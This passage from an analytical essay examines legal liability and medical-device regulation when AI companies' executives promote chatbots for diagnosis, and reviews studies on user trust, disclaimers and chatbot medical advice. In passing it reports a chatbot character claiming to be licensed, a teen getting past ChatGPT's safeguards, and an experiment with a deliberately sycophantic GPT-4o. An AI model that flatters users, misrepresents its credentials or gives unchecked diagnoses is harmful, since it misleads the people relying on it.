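Anna also has to prove that the promise was false, and her missed tumour isn't enough for that. The promise was that Halden would be as good as a radiologist on average, and radiologists miss tumours too. If tests show that they miss 10% of tumours like hers and Halden misses 25%, the promise was false. If both miss 10%, it was true, and her warranty claim fails even though the chatbot was wrong about her.

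A misrepresentation claim faces the same problem, and Anna must also show that her reliance was justified. Halden will argue that nobody who has seen a warning about mistakes can reasonably skip an appointment because of a post. Anna can reply that the post came from the head of the company and made a specific claim about the task she had in mind. A jury could agree with either side. She could also plead ordinary negligence, since Pierce endorsed the view that an assurance of safety can be negligent if it hides a danger.

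If Anna had tried the chatbot on a friend's recommendation and never seen the post, her misrepresentation claim would fail, and her warranty claim almost certainly would too. Her design claim would be about as strong as before, because the post would still show that Halden expected people to upload scans.

| Route | Anna read the post | Anna never saw it | Halden's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
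| Failure to warn | Good chance | Possible, if a clearer warning would have reached her | She ignored the warning she had |
| Design defect | Good chance | Good chance | The chatbot's answer isn't a product |
| Express warranty | Possible, if the promise was false and the subscription counts as goods | Almost certainly fails | The terms are the whole agreement |
| Misrepresentation | Possible, if the promise was false and her reliance was justified | Fails | The warnings made her reliance unreasonable |

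*Benavides* fits this pattern. The driver hadn't heard Musk's promises, but the claims about design and warnings still reached the jury.

### Breaking the terms of use

Halden could also argue that Anna caused her own injury by breaking its rules. OpenAI has used this defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. They sued for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

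In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable" and "improper" use, PC Gamer reports. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said Raine had violated its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it in connection with self-harm and getting round its safety measures. OpenAI also cited its advice not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

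Edelson's reply is powerful if the chat logs support it, because a safety measure that a distressed teenager can talk his way past may itself be a design defect. The word "unforeseeable" is also awkward for OpenAI, which evidently foresaw the use when it wrote a rule against it. But no executive had invited anyone to discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had consistently forbidden the use, so its defence is stronger than Halden's would be.

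In its terms, Halden didn't forbid Anna to upload the scan, but it did tell her not to believe the answer, even though its chief executive had praised the service's accuracy. Under the Third Restatement, disclaimers and waivers don't bar an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury. Halden can use the terms to support an argument about warnings or fault, but the terms alone don't remove its liability to Anna.

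The more realistic defence is comparative fault, in which the jury divides the blame. Jurors might well think that Anna should have kept an appointment she already had. If they put 30% of the blame on her, she would recover $700,000 of her $1 million. If they put 60% on her, the state would matter a great deal:

California: $1,000,000 × 0.40 = $400,000

Florida: $0

Since 2023, Florida has denied damages to most plaintiffs who are more than half to blame for their own injuries. Jurors will probably blame Anna less if she did what the head of the company suggested. An executive's invitation can therefore be worth a lot of money to a plaintiff, even if the claim doesn't require proof that the plaintiff relied on it.

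### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability generally doesn't cover ideas, because courts have long refused to treat them as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia weren't a product, in a case involving two people who had relied on the book, eaten a poisonous mushroom, and needed liver transplants. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

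The first major ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, took his own life in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier model. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

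Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages and the human mannerisms of its characters, but that claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations fell outside product liability. She also held that the company had a duty of care because, by releasing the app, it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. An injured user might therefore still sue for negligence if a later court called a chatbot a service rather than a product.

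Goldman, a law professor who would not treat any online service as a product, objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that design can't be separated from content, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The objection has some force in Anna's case. The sentence "I see no sign of cancer" is content, and Halden's decision to let the chatbot give an all-clear is design. Yet the design did harm only through the sentence. But Anna wanted to know what was on the scan rather than to find ideas, so she used the chatbot more like a pilot's chart than an encyclopedia.

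Conway's ruling on Garcia's deceptive-practices claim also shows why reliance matters. The app offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and Setzer had talked to one that said it was licensed. Garcia hadn't specifically alleged that he believed this, but the claim survived because she did allege that he thought the characters were real.

The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the ruling. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle on confidential terms in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may follow it but don't have to.

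Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on another Florida case, over the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That argument is reasonable if the gunman hid his intentions, but it would not help a company whose chief executive had asked for the uploads that led to the injury.

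### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She doubted that a language model's output expressed any human choice. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and Goldman thinks words strung together are speech by definition.

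Chatbot output is probably speech in some sense. Users have an interest in reading it, and a government that banned chatbots from criticising it would clearly be practising censorship. But this doesn't settle liability. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour is harmless is also speaking, and can still be liable for malpractice. It is hard to decide when a chatbot's answer is more like a doctor's advice and when it is more like a book.

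Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects X when a user posts bad medical advice. The protection is much less clear when a company's own model writes the advice, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. A company could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, but nobody else wrote that Anna's scan showed no cancer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's main authors, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces, but courts have hardly tested the point.

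The Constitution doesn't protect the chief executive's post if it was a false statement made to promote a product, and Section 230 doesn't apply to the post because the company wrote it. Anna's warranty and misrepresentation claims therefore largely avoid these two defences, but they require her to have seen the post. Her design claim doesn't require that, but it is more vulnerable to both defences because it concerns what the chatbot said.

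### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, what instructions it gives, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the directive's introductory recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings can't make an otherwise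 defective product safe.

If Anna lived in Vienna, she wouldn't have to show that she had read the chief executive's post, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. The directive doesn't mention executives' posts, but a court could easily treat a post that names a product and recommends a use as part of the product's presentation. Halden's terms would also count, as part of the instructions, and the court would have to weigh the post and the terms together. Halden couldn't exclude its liability by contract, though a court could reduce Anna's compensation if she was partly at fault.

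The directive also makes complex products easier to challenge. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. American plaintiffs can also demand documents, but they usually get no such presumption.

Anna might still lose because the directive excludes information from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the application time as two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Halden would compare its chatbot's answer to the column. Anna would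 reply that the newspaper merely carried the advice, whereas analysing the scan was the software's function, and software is now a product. Her argument seems stronger, but the directive doesn't specify how to distinguish information from a faulty function.

A chatbot on the market by 9 December 2026 remains under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. However, the new rules treat a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes through an update. AI companies replace their models every few months, so their chatbots are unlikely to stay under the older directive for long.

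## Can an executive's words change what a product is legally for?

Anna can sue Halden only after she is hurt. Product regulation can apply earlier, by requiring a company to show that a product is safe before selling it. But many of these rules cover only products meant for a particular use. A camera app that would otherwise be ordinary software is a medical device if its maker sells it for finding skin cancer. An executive who promotes a new use may therefore bring a product under rules that the company wrote its terms to avoid.

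### The American test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The regulation 21 CFR 801.4, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines this intent as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling, or their representatives. The FDA can infer it from advertising, "oral or written statements", the product's design and the way the company distributes it. A chief executive represents the company, so a speech or a post can be evidence even if it contradicts the terms of use.

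The FDA has used a chief executive's words as evidence before, though under tobacco law. In 2019 it warned the e-cigarette maker Juul against selling its product as safer than cigarettes without permission, citing among its evidence a "Letter from the CEO" on Juul's website. A company also can't settle what its product is legally for through its own label. In July 2025 the FDA told Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although Whoop maintained that the feature was for wellness.

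A company's knowledge of how people use its product is weaker evidence than its promotion of that use. If the FDA has authorised a device for one purpose, it can't conclude that the maker intends a second purpose solely because the maker knows that doctors use the device for it. This rule doesn't cover ChatGPT, which isn't an authorised device and gets most of its health questions from people who aren't doctors, so it's unclear whether knowledge alone would be enough. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022) argues more broadly that the agency must always look beyond "mere knowledge". An executive's invitation matters because it shows that the company encouraged the use as well as knowing about it.

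A product's design can support or undercut an executive's invitation to use it. The FDA said in the preamble to the 2021 version of the rule, quoted in Sidley (2021), that it may consider a product's characteristics when deciding whether the product is a device. If a chatbot interprets every X-ray it receives, its behavior fits a promise to read X-rays. Reliable refusals are good evidence that the company doesn't intend that use, and better evidence than a disclaimer, because they change what the product does.

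### Wellness, decision support and chatbots

In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk products that connect healthy habits with a chronic condition. An app marketed for better sleep is therefore outside the definition, while one marketed to help people with diabetes live well through exercise may be a device that the FDA chooses not to regulate. An app marketed to tell people whether they have diabetes qualifies for neither exemption.

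Another exclusion covers software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions. The first, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the maker must not intend the software to analyse medical images. The software must also display or analyse medical information, make its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for them. A chatbot that tells patients what their scans show fails at least the first and third conditions.

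The first condition may explain why OpenAI bans the analysis of medical images only in its product for hospitals. Software for doctors can qualify for the exclusion if it doesn't analyze images. Software for patients can't qualify even then, so OpenAI would gain less from a ban there.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software and wellness products on 6 January 2026, and reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA became more lenient towards software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, and towards wellness products that measure things like blood pressure. The second change relaxed the limit that Whoop had exceeded six months earlier. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA's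 commissioner presented the revisions as promoting innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. Neither change exempts software that diagnoses patients directly.

General chatbots are hard to classify because they can be used for almost anything. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, states that the large models behind chatbots generally aren't meant for a specific medical use. But it also includes software that gives patients a "patient-specific diagnosis" among the devices the agency focuses on. ChatGPT can fit either description, depending on who is using it. The briefing adds that a model may go beyond its maker's intended purpose without being prompted to, for instance by adding a new diagnosis to a summary of a doctor's appointment.

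In practice, the FDA has not regulated general chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that they don't currently fall under the agency's purview, and that it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't explain when a generative AI function is a device, which is what a chatbot company most needs to know. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

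### The European definitions

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has a similar definition that also covers promotional statements. A company therefore can't limit a product's intended purpose to the uses in its manual if its chief executive publicly advertises another.

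The AI Act has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses that don't fit the intended purpose but that the provider should expect from ordinary human behaviour. A system's intended purpose can make it "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, but foreseeable misuse can't. Providers whose systems are already high-risk do have to plan for such misuse. Uploading scans against a company's advice is probably misuse, but the company will struggle to call it that if its chief executive has asked people to do it.

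The EU's approach gives careful companies more control over what a product is legally for than the American one does, because it relies on what the provider communicates. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain. A competitor argued that it was a medical device, but the maker had not designed it for medical use. The court held that equipment for studying the body is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. The FDA could have considered more evidence, because it can also look at a product's design and distribution.

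*How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some providers of general-purpose AI systems were excluding high-risk uses from their usage policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. The lawyer Dessislava Savova, cited by CEE Legal Matters, thinks such a provider could argue that failing to prevent a use differs from designing a system for it. She adds that the argument fails if the provider's own documentation refers to the high-risk use. An executive's promotional statement could presumably defeat the argument too.

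The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a company whose chatbot counts as a medical device must already comply with it.

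### One sentence under both systems

Suppose Halden's chief executive says at a launch event, "Upload your chest scan and Halden will tell you whether you have a tumour." The company's terms still rule out diagnosis.

In the United States, the executive's sentence counts as an oral statement by a company representative, and finding a tumour in a particular person's scan counts as diagnosis. The wellness exclusion doesn't apply because cancer is a disease, and the decision-support exclusion doesn't apply because the software analyses an image for a patient. If the chatbot also accepts scans and gives diagnoses, its design supports the statement. The FDA would have a strong case that the scan-reading function is a device. It still wouldn't regulate Halden's help with recipes, because it has authority only over functions that meet the definition of a device.

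Halden would then need authorisation. Most AI devices have got it by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Halden would find that difficult, because the FDA has never authorised a generative AI device that it could use as a comparison. It would probably have to use a slower route for new kinds of device and present evidence on how often the chatbot misses tumours. Until then, it could withdraw the claim and train the model to decline scans, since withdrawing the claim alone would leave the design as evidence of the product's intended use.

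In the EU, what an executive says at a launch event counts as a promotional statement, so promising tumour detection makes it part of the product's intended purpose. Software intended for diagnosis is a medical device, and because a missed tumour is so serious, an independent body would have to assess the software before Halden sold it. That requirement would make the software high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028.

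Less specific statements have weaker effects:

| What the chief executive says | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| "Upload your chest scan and Halden will tell you whether you have a tumour" | Strong evidence of a diagnostic use | Tumour detection is probably an intended purpose |
| "Halden is a better diagnostician than most doctors" | Some evidence, especially if the chatbot gives diagnoses | Arguable, because it praises an ability without inviting a use |
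| "Many people ask Halden about their health" | Shows knowledge, which may not be enough | Probably a foreseeable use, not an intended one |

Altman's remark at the Federal Reserve resembles the second sentence, and he followed it with a caution. Musk's posts about medical images are closer to the first, though he asked for "analysis" and never promised that Grok would find a particular disease. The usual objection that a passing remark is weak evidence of intent is convincing for Altman, but less so for Musk, who has repeated the invitation over sixteen months while Grok accepted the images.

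### Could a chatbot practise medicine without a licence?

American states license doctors, and their laws depend on what someone does or claims to be rather than on a product's intended use. Sparks's November 2024 argument against Grok rests on Texas's definition of practising medicine. Under that definition, a person practises medicine if they diagnose, treat or offer to treat disease and either claim to be a doctor or charge for the service "directly or indirectly". Musk had never called Grok a doctor, but only paying subscribers could use it. Sparks also cites a 2021 decision, *Lowry v. Texas Medical Board*, in which a former doctor practised medicine by interpreting brain recordings for a licensed colleague, although he never dealt with the patients.

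Texas could accuse xAI of practising medicine even though a chatbot isn't a person, because state law generally counts a corporation as one. Sparks adds that Texas bars corporations from practising medicine because they might interfere with a doctor's judgement, and that xAI controls whatever judgement Grok has. The payment requirement is harder to meet, because xAI gave non-paying users access to Grok within weeks of his article. For those users, the state would have to treat something like advertising revenue as an indirect charge.

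One could also argue that information is not treatment. A medical encyclopedia needs no licence, and a chatbot does much the same thing when it explains what a torn ligament is. This argument works well for general answers but poorly for a diagnosis from one patient's scan, since the Texas definition includes diagnosis. The Constitution may still protect such a diagnosis. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled for Ronald Hines, a retired vet who had emailed advice about animals he had never examined. The court held that Texas had restricted his speech without adequate justification. Hines was a human expert, though, and a court might give less weight to a company's interest in its software's diagnoses.

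Private plaintiffs have adopted the theory. Scott Winters accuses ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence (Hansen, *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*), and so do Sam Nelson's parents (Lindell, *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*). The plaintiffs also have to show that the missing licence matters to their injury. A licensed doctor can give bad advice too, so the quality of ChatGPT's answers will probably matter more.

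On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, asking a court to stop the company's chatbots from presenting themselves as doctors. The licensing law quoted in Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) doesn't require the state to show that anyone was injured. McDermott's *Character flaw* describes the case as the first enforcement action to accuse a chatbot of unauthorised medical practice. The case is about what the characters told users, not about an executive's promise. No court appears to have decided yet, in this case or the private ones, whether a chatbot can practise medicine.

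### New state laws on AI and health professions

Some states have passed laws specifically for AI instead of relying on older ones. California's, in force since January 2026, bans terms in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. State licensing boards can enforce it against companies that develop or deploy the system. A company whose chatbot introduces itself as "Dr Lee, licensed psychiatrist" would break this law. A chief executive who calls a chatbot better than most doctors probably wouldn't, because the claim makes clear that no doctor is answering.

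Illinois went further in August 2025. It bars companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Because the ban covers advertising, an executive who recommended a chatbot as a therapist could create legal trouble for the company in Illinois even if the terms of use said "not therapy". Encouraging people to talk to the chatbot about a bad day would be much harder to prosecute.

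*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that had banned them by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Legislators aimed these laws at the companies that offer the chatbots, which avoids much of the argument about whether software can be a person practising a profession. But a ban on AI therapy does not cover an invitation to upload an X-ray.

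### Has any regulator acted on an executive's words?

No regulator appears to have reclassified a general chatbot because of something an executive said. The FDA could in principle apply its existing test to Musk's posts without new guidance. But if it declared a general chatbot to be a device, it would have to decide which of the chatbot's many answers were diagnoses and how to test them. The Congressional Research Service describes some people who would prefer to regulate such systems more like health care providers than like devices.

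The FDA could take the more modest step of sending a warning letter that tells a company a particular claim, such as an invitation to submit scans, describes an unauthorised device. The company could then either drop the claim and the function or apply for authorisation. The FDA did roughly this with Whoop, whose feature was narrower and easier to classify.

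## Do users follow the promise or the warning?

The deception test, the law on warnings and the rules on intended purpose all assume that a company's words affect what people do with its product. For an executive's promise to lead to harm, people usually have to hear it, think better of the product because of it, discount the warning, and then use the product more or check it less. Neither of the two best-documented cases establishes the first step. Nobody showed that George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, had heard Musk's claims about Autopilot, and Scott Winters doesn't allege that he heard Altman's claims about medicine.

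Much of the evidence on the later steps comes from studies of driving, where researchers can record both what people believe and what they do with their hands.

### What a name suggests

A product's name is a short promise about what the product can do. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, surveyed drivers by telephone about the names of five driver-assistance systems then on sale. Teoh (2020), *What's in a name?*, reports that the survey included 2,005 drivers, each of whom answered questions about two of the names. The interviewers didn't mention brands or describe the systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot" on, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. A larger share also thought each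 of the other behaviours in the survey, including texting, would be safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name.

So one word can raise people's estimate of a product. But "Autopilot" was already famous in 2018, and some of these drivers had probably read about Tesla or heard Musk talk about it. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent owners of its cars or people who had used Autopilot.

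*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a British survey of 2,186 people, conducted in March 2025, about what a driver could do with various systems switched on. The survey in effect tested a disclaimer inside a product name, because it included both "Full Self-Driving" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name Tesla adopted after California charged it with misleading advertising.

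| Wrong answer | "Full Self-Driving" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can take their hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% |
| The driver can watch TV on a built-in screen | 18% | 13% |
| The driver can use a handheld phone | 18% | 12% |
| The driver can sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% |
| The driver doesn't have full legal responsibility | 32% | 31% |

The extra word reduced errors about what drivers can do by roughly a third, but hardly changed what people thought about legal responsibility. Even the reduction in errors may be overestimated, because the same people answered for both names and could have guessed that the longer one meant a weaker system.

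People who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars made more mistakes. Of these, 40% thought a driver could use a handheld phone with Autopilot on, compared with 7% of people who were unaware of such cars. Some of the gap probably arises because people who know little tend to answer "don't know". Still, closely following the promises and warnings evidently didn't keep people from believing the promises.

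### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) ran an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, and reported it in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. They trained 90 people who had never driven with such a system to use a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which can steer, brake and accelerate on mapped motorways. They covered the car's badges and never mentioned its real name.

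Half the participants learned to use "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned to use "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its abilities and how much work it saved. Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information. In each group, some people read a printed guide, some watched a video, and some rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system.

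After the training, 88 of the 90 participants understood the warning that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Yet in all eight situations that the questionnaire described, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision by itself. The car probably couldn't have handled most of those situations. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. McGee had likewise believed both that he was responsible and that the car would stop.

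Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a Maryland motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. In the first analysed stretch, the AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 81% of the time, and the DriveAssist drivers 61%. Over all the analysed stretches, the figures were 88% and 77%. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the difference measures confidence more than misuse.

The results on safety are less clear. When the car handed back control without notice, 23% of the AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds to respond, compared with 6% of the others. But on the main test, the share of drivers who responded within four seconds, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only 76 usable responses and a researcher told slow drivers to take the wheel.

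Half an hour of driving did not correct the mistakes. The two groups' answers about collisions moved closer together, but mainly because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident. The share of them who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The car had worked well on a quiet motorway, and they had not seen where it would fail.

The demonstration is the closest thing in this research to an executive's promise. In the AutonoDrive version, the researcher dramatically raised his hands from the wheel, relaxed, and said the system was useful and reliable. The people who watched him kept their hands off the wheel more in the first part of their own drive than those who had seen the AutonoDrive video, and more than any of the DriveAssist groups. However, only about 15 people watched him, and they had also heard the grander name and the more flattering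 description, so Singer and Jenness couldn't separate the effects of the three.

In a 2018 simulator study, drivers who had read an introduction that encouraged trust looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. In a 2013 simulator study, 51 people drove three times with adaptive cruise control after reading different descriptions of it. Those whose description left out its problems trusted it at first but ended up trusting it the least.

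The second study suggests that experience can correct the expectations a promise creates, as long as users see the product fail. A driver may notice when cruise control misses a car ahead, but someone whose chatbot misreads a scan may not find out for months.

### What owners do

An IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of such systems weakened Tesla's objection to the naming survey. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users and 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users.

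The Cadillac figure weakens the case for blaming Musk. Cadillac's chief executive was not famous for promising self-driving cars, and the name "Super Cruise" had misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in the naming survey. But Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. Owners may have learned more from what the car let them do than from anything an executive said. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't show how much of the gap came from the systems or their marketing.

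A later survey of 1,260 owners suggests that design may also affect how drivers use these systems. Some systems stay on when the driver steers a little, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose systems stay on were 40 to 48% less likely to expect to stay hands-free where most people would feel uneasy. One possible reason is that drivers whose systems switch off don't want to keep switching them back on.

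Evidence that trusting a system leads people to use it more is weak. According to the summary of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), trust unexpectedly did not appear to influence how much drivers used the automation or whether they meant to buy it. Drivers reported using it less when the road was riskier, but they also reported doing more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with it. A promise may therefore affect how closely people check a product more than how often they use it.

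### Do AI disclaimers change what people do?

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about chatbot flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat that said the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

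The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and in its performance, by 0.11. They also made people a little less likely to say they would use it again.

But the warnings did not reliably change how the chatbot affected users' judgment. People who read a warning were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who saw none.

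This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. With the explicit warnings, the estimated drop in users' belief that they were right was 0.08 or 0.09, and the margin of error extended to about 0.2. A small but useful effect is still possible. The experiment tested warnings about flattery in personal disputes, and after a warning, people may find it easier to discount a factual error than praise. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a label such as "may make mistakes" would work better.

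*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people who rated short passages of advice, also found no significant effect from where a disclaimer appeared. Adding phrases such as "experts recommend" didn't raise their trust either. But people's own ratings of how much a warning influenced them can be unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average influence rating of 3.12 to passages that had no disclaimer, almost as high as the 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer in bold.

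*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), however, cites earlier studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and kept them from relying too much on AI. Warnings can work, but a company can't assume that its own does. Lower trust on a questionnaire wouldn't prove it, because in the largest of these experiments trust fell while the advice seems to have kept most of its influence.

### A chatbot that does well alone

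In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The trial is the most direct evidence on what executives have promised about medicine.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. They agreed on the right next step for each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service's website. Participants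 imagined they were the patient, chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right next step when working alone |
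|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people who used these models did much worse than the models. Fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right next step. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the next step, but worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

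In the trial, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that people left out details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also sensitive to wording. Similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage drew opposite advice in the two conversations that Florida cites against OpenAI, which appear to come from this trial.

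The second loss, from 69% to under 34.5%, occurred when people chose what to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants had no good way to pick the right one. The conditions they listed were correct 38.7% of the time, hardly better than the models' suggestions overall. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident", so the tone of an answer may influence people even when it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

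A promise based on strong test scores can still fail when patients use the product, because they have to decide which facts matter, ask the question and judge the reply. Altman's statement that ChatGPT was usually a better diagnostician than most doctors could be true of written cases and still mislead a patient.

Tests without human participants also failed to reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a second AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

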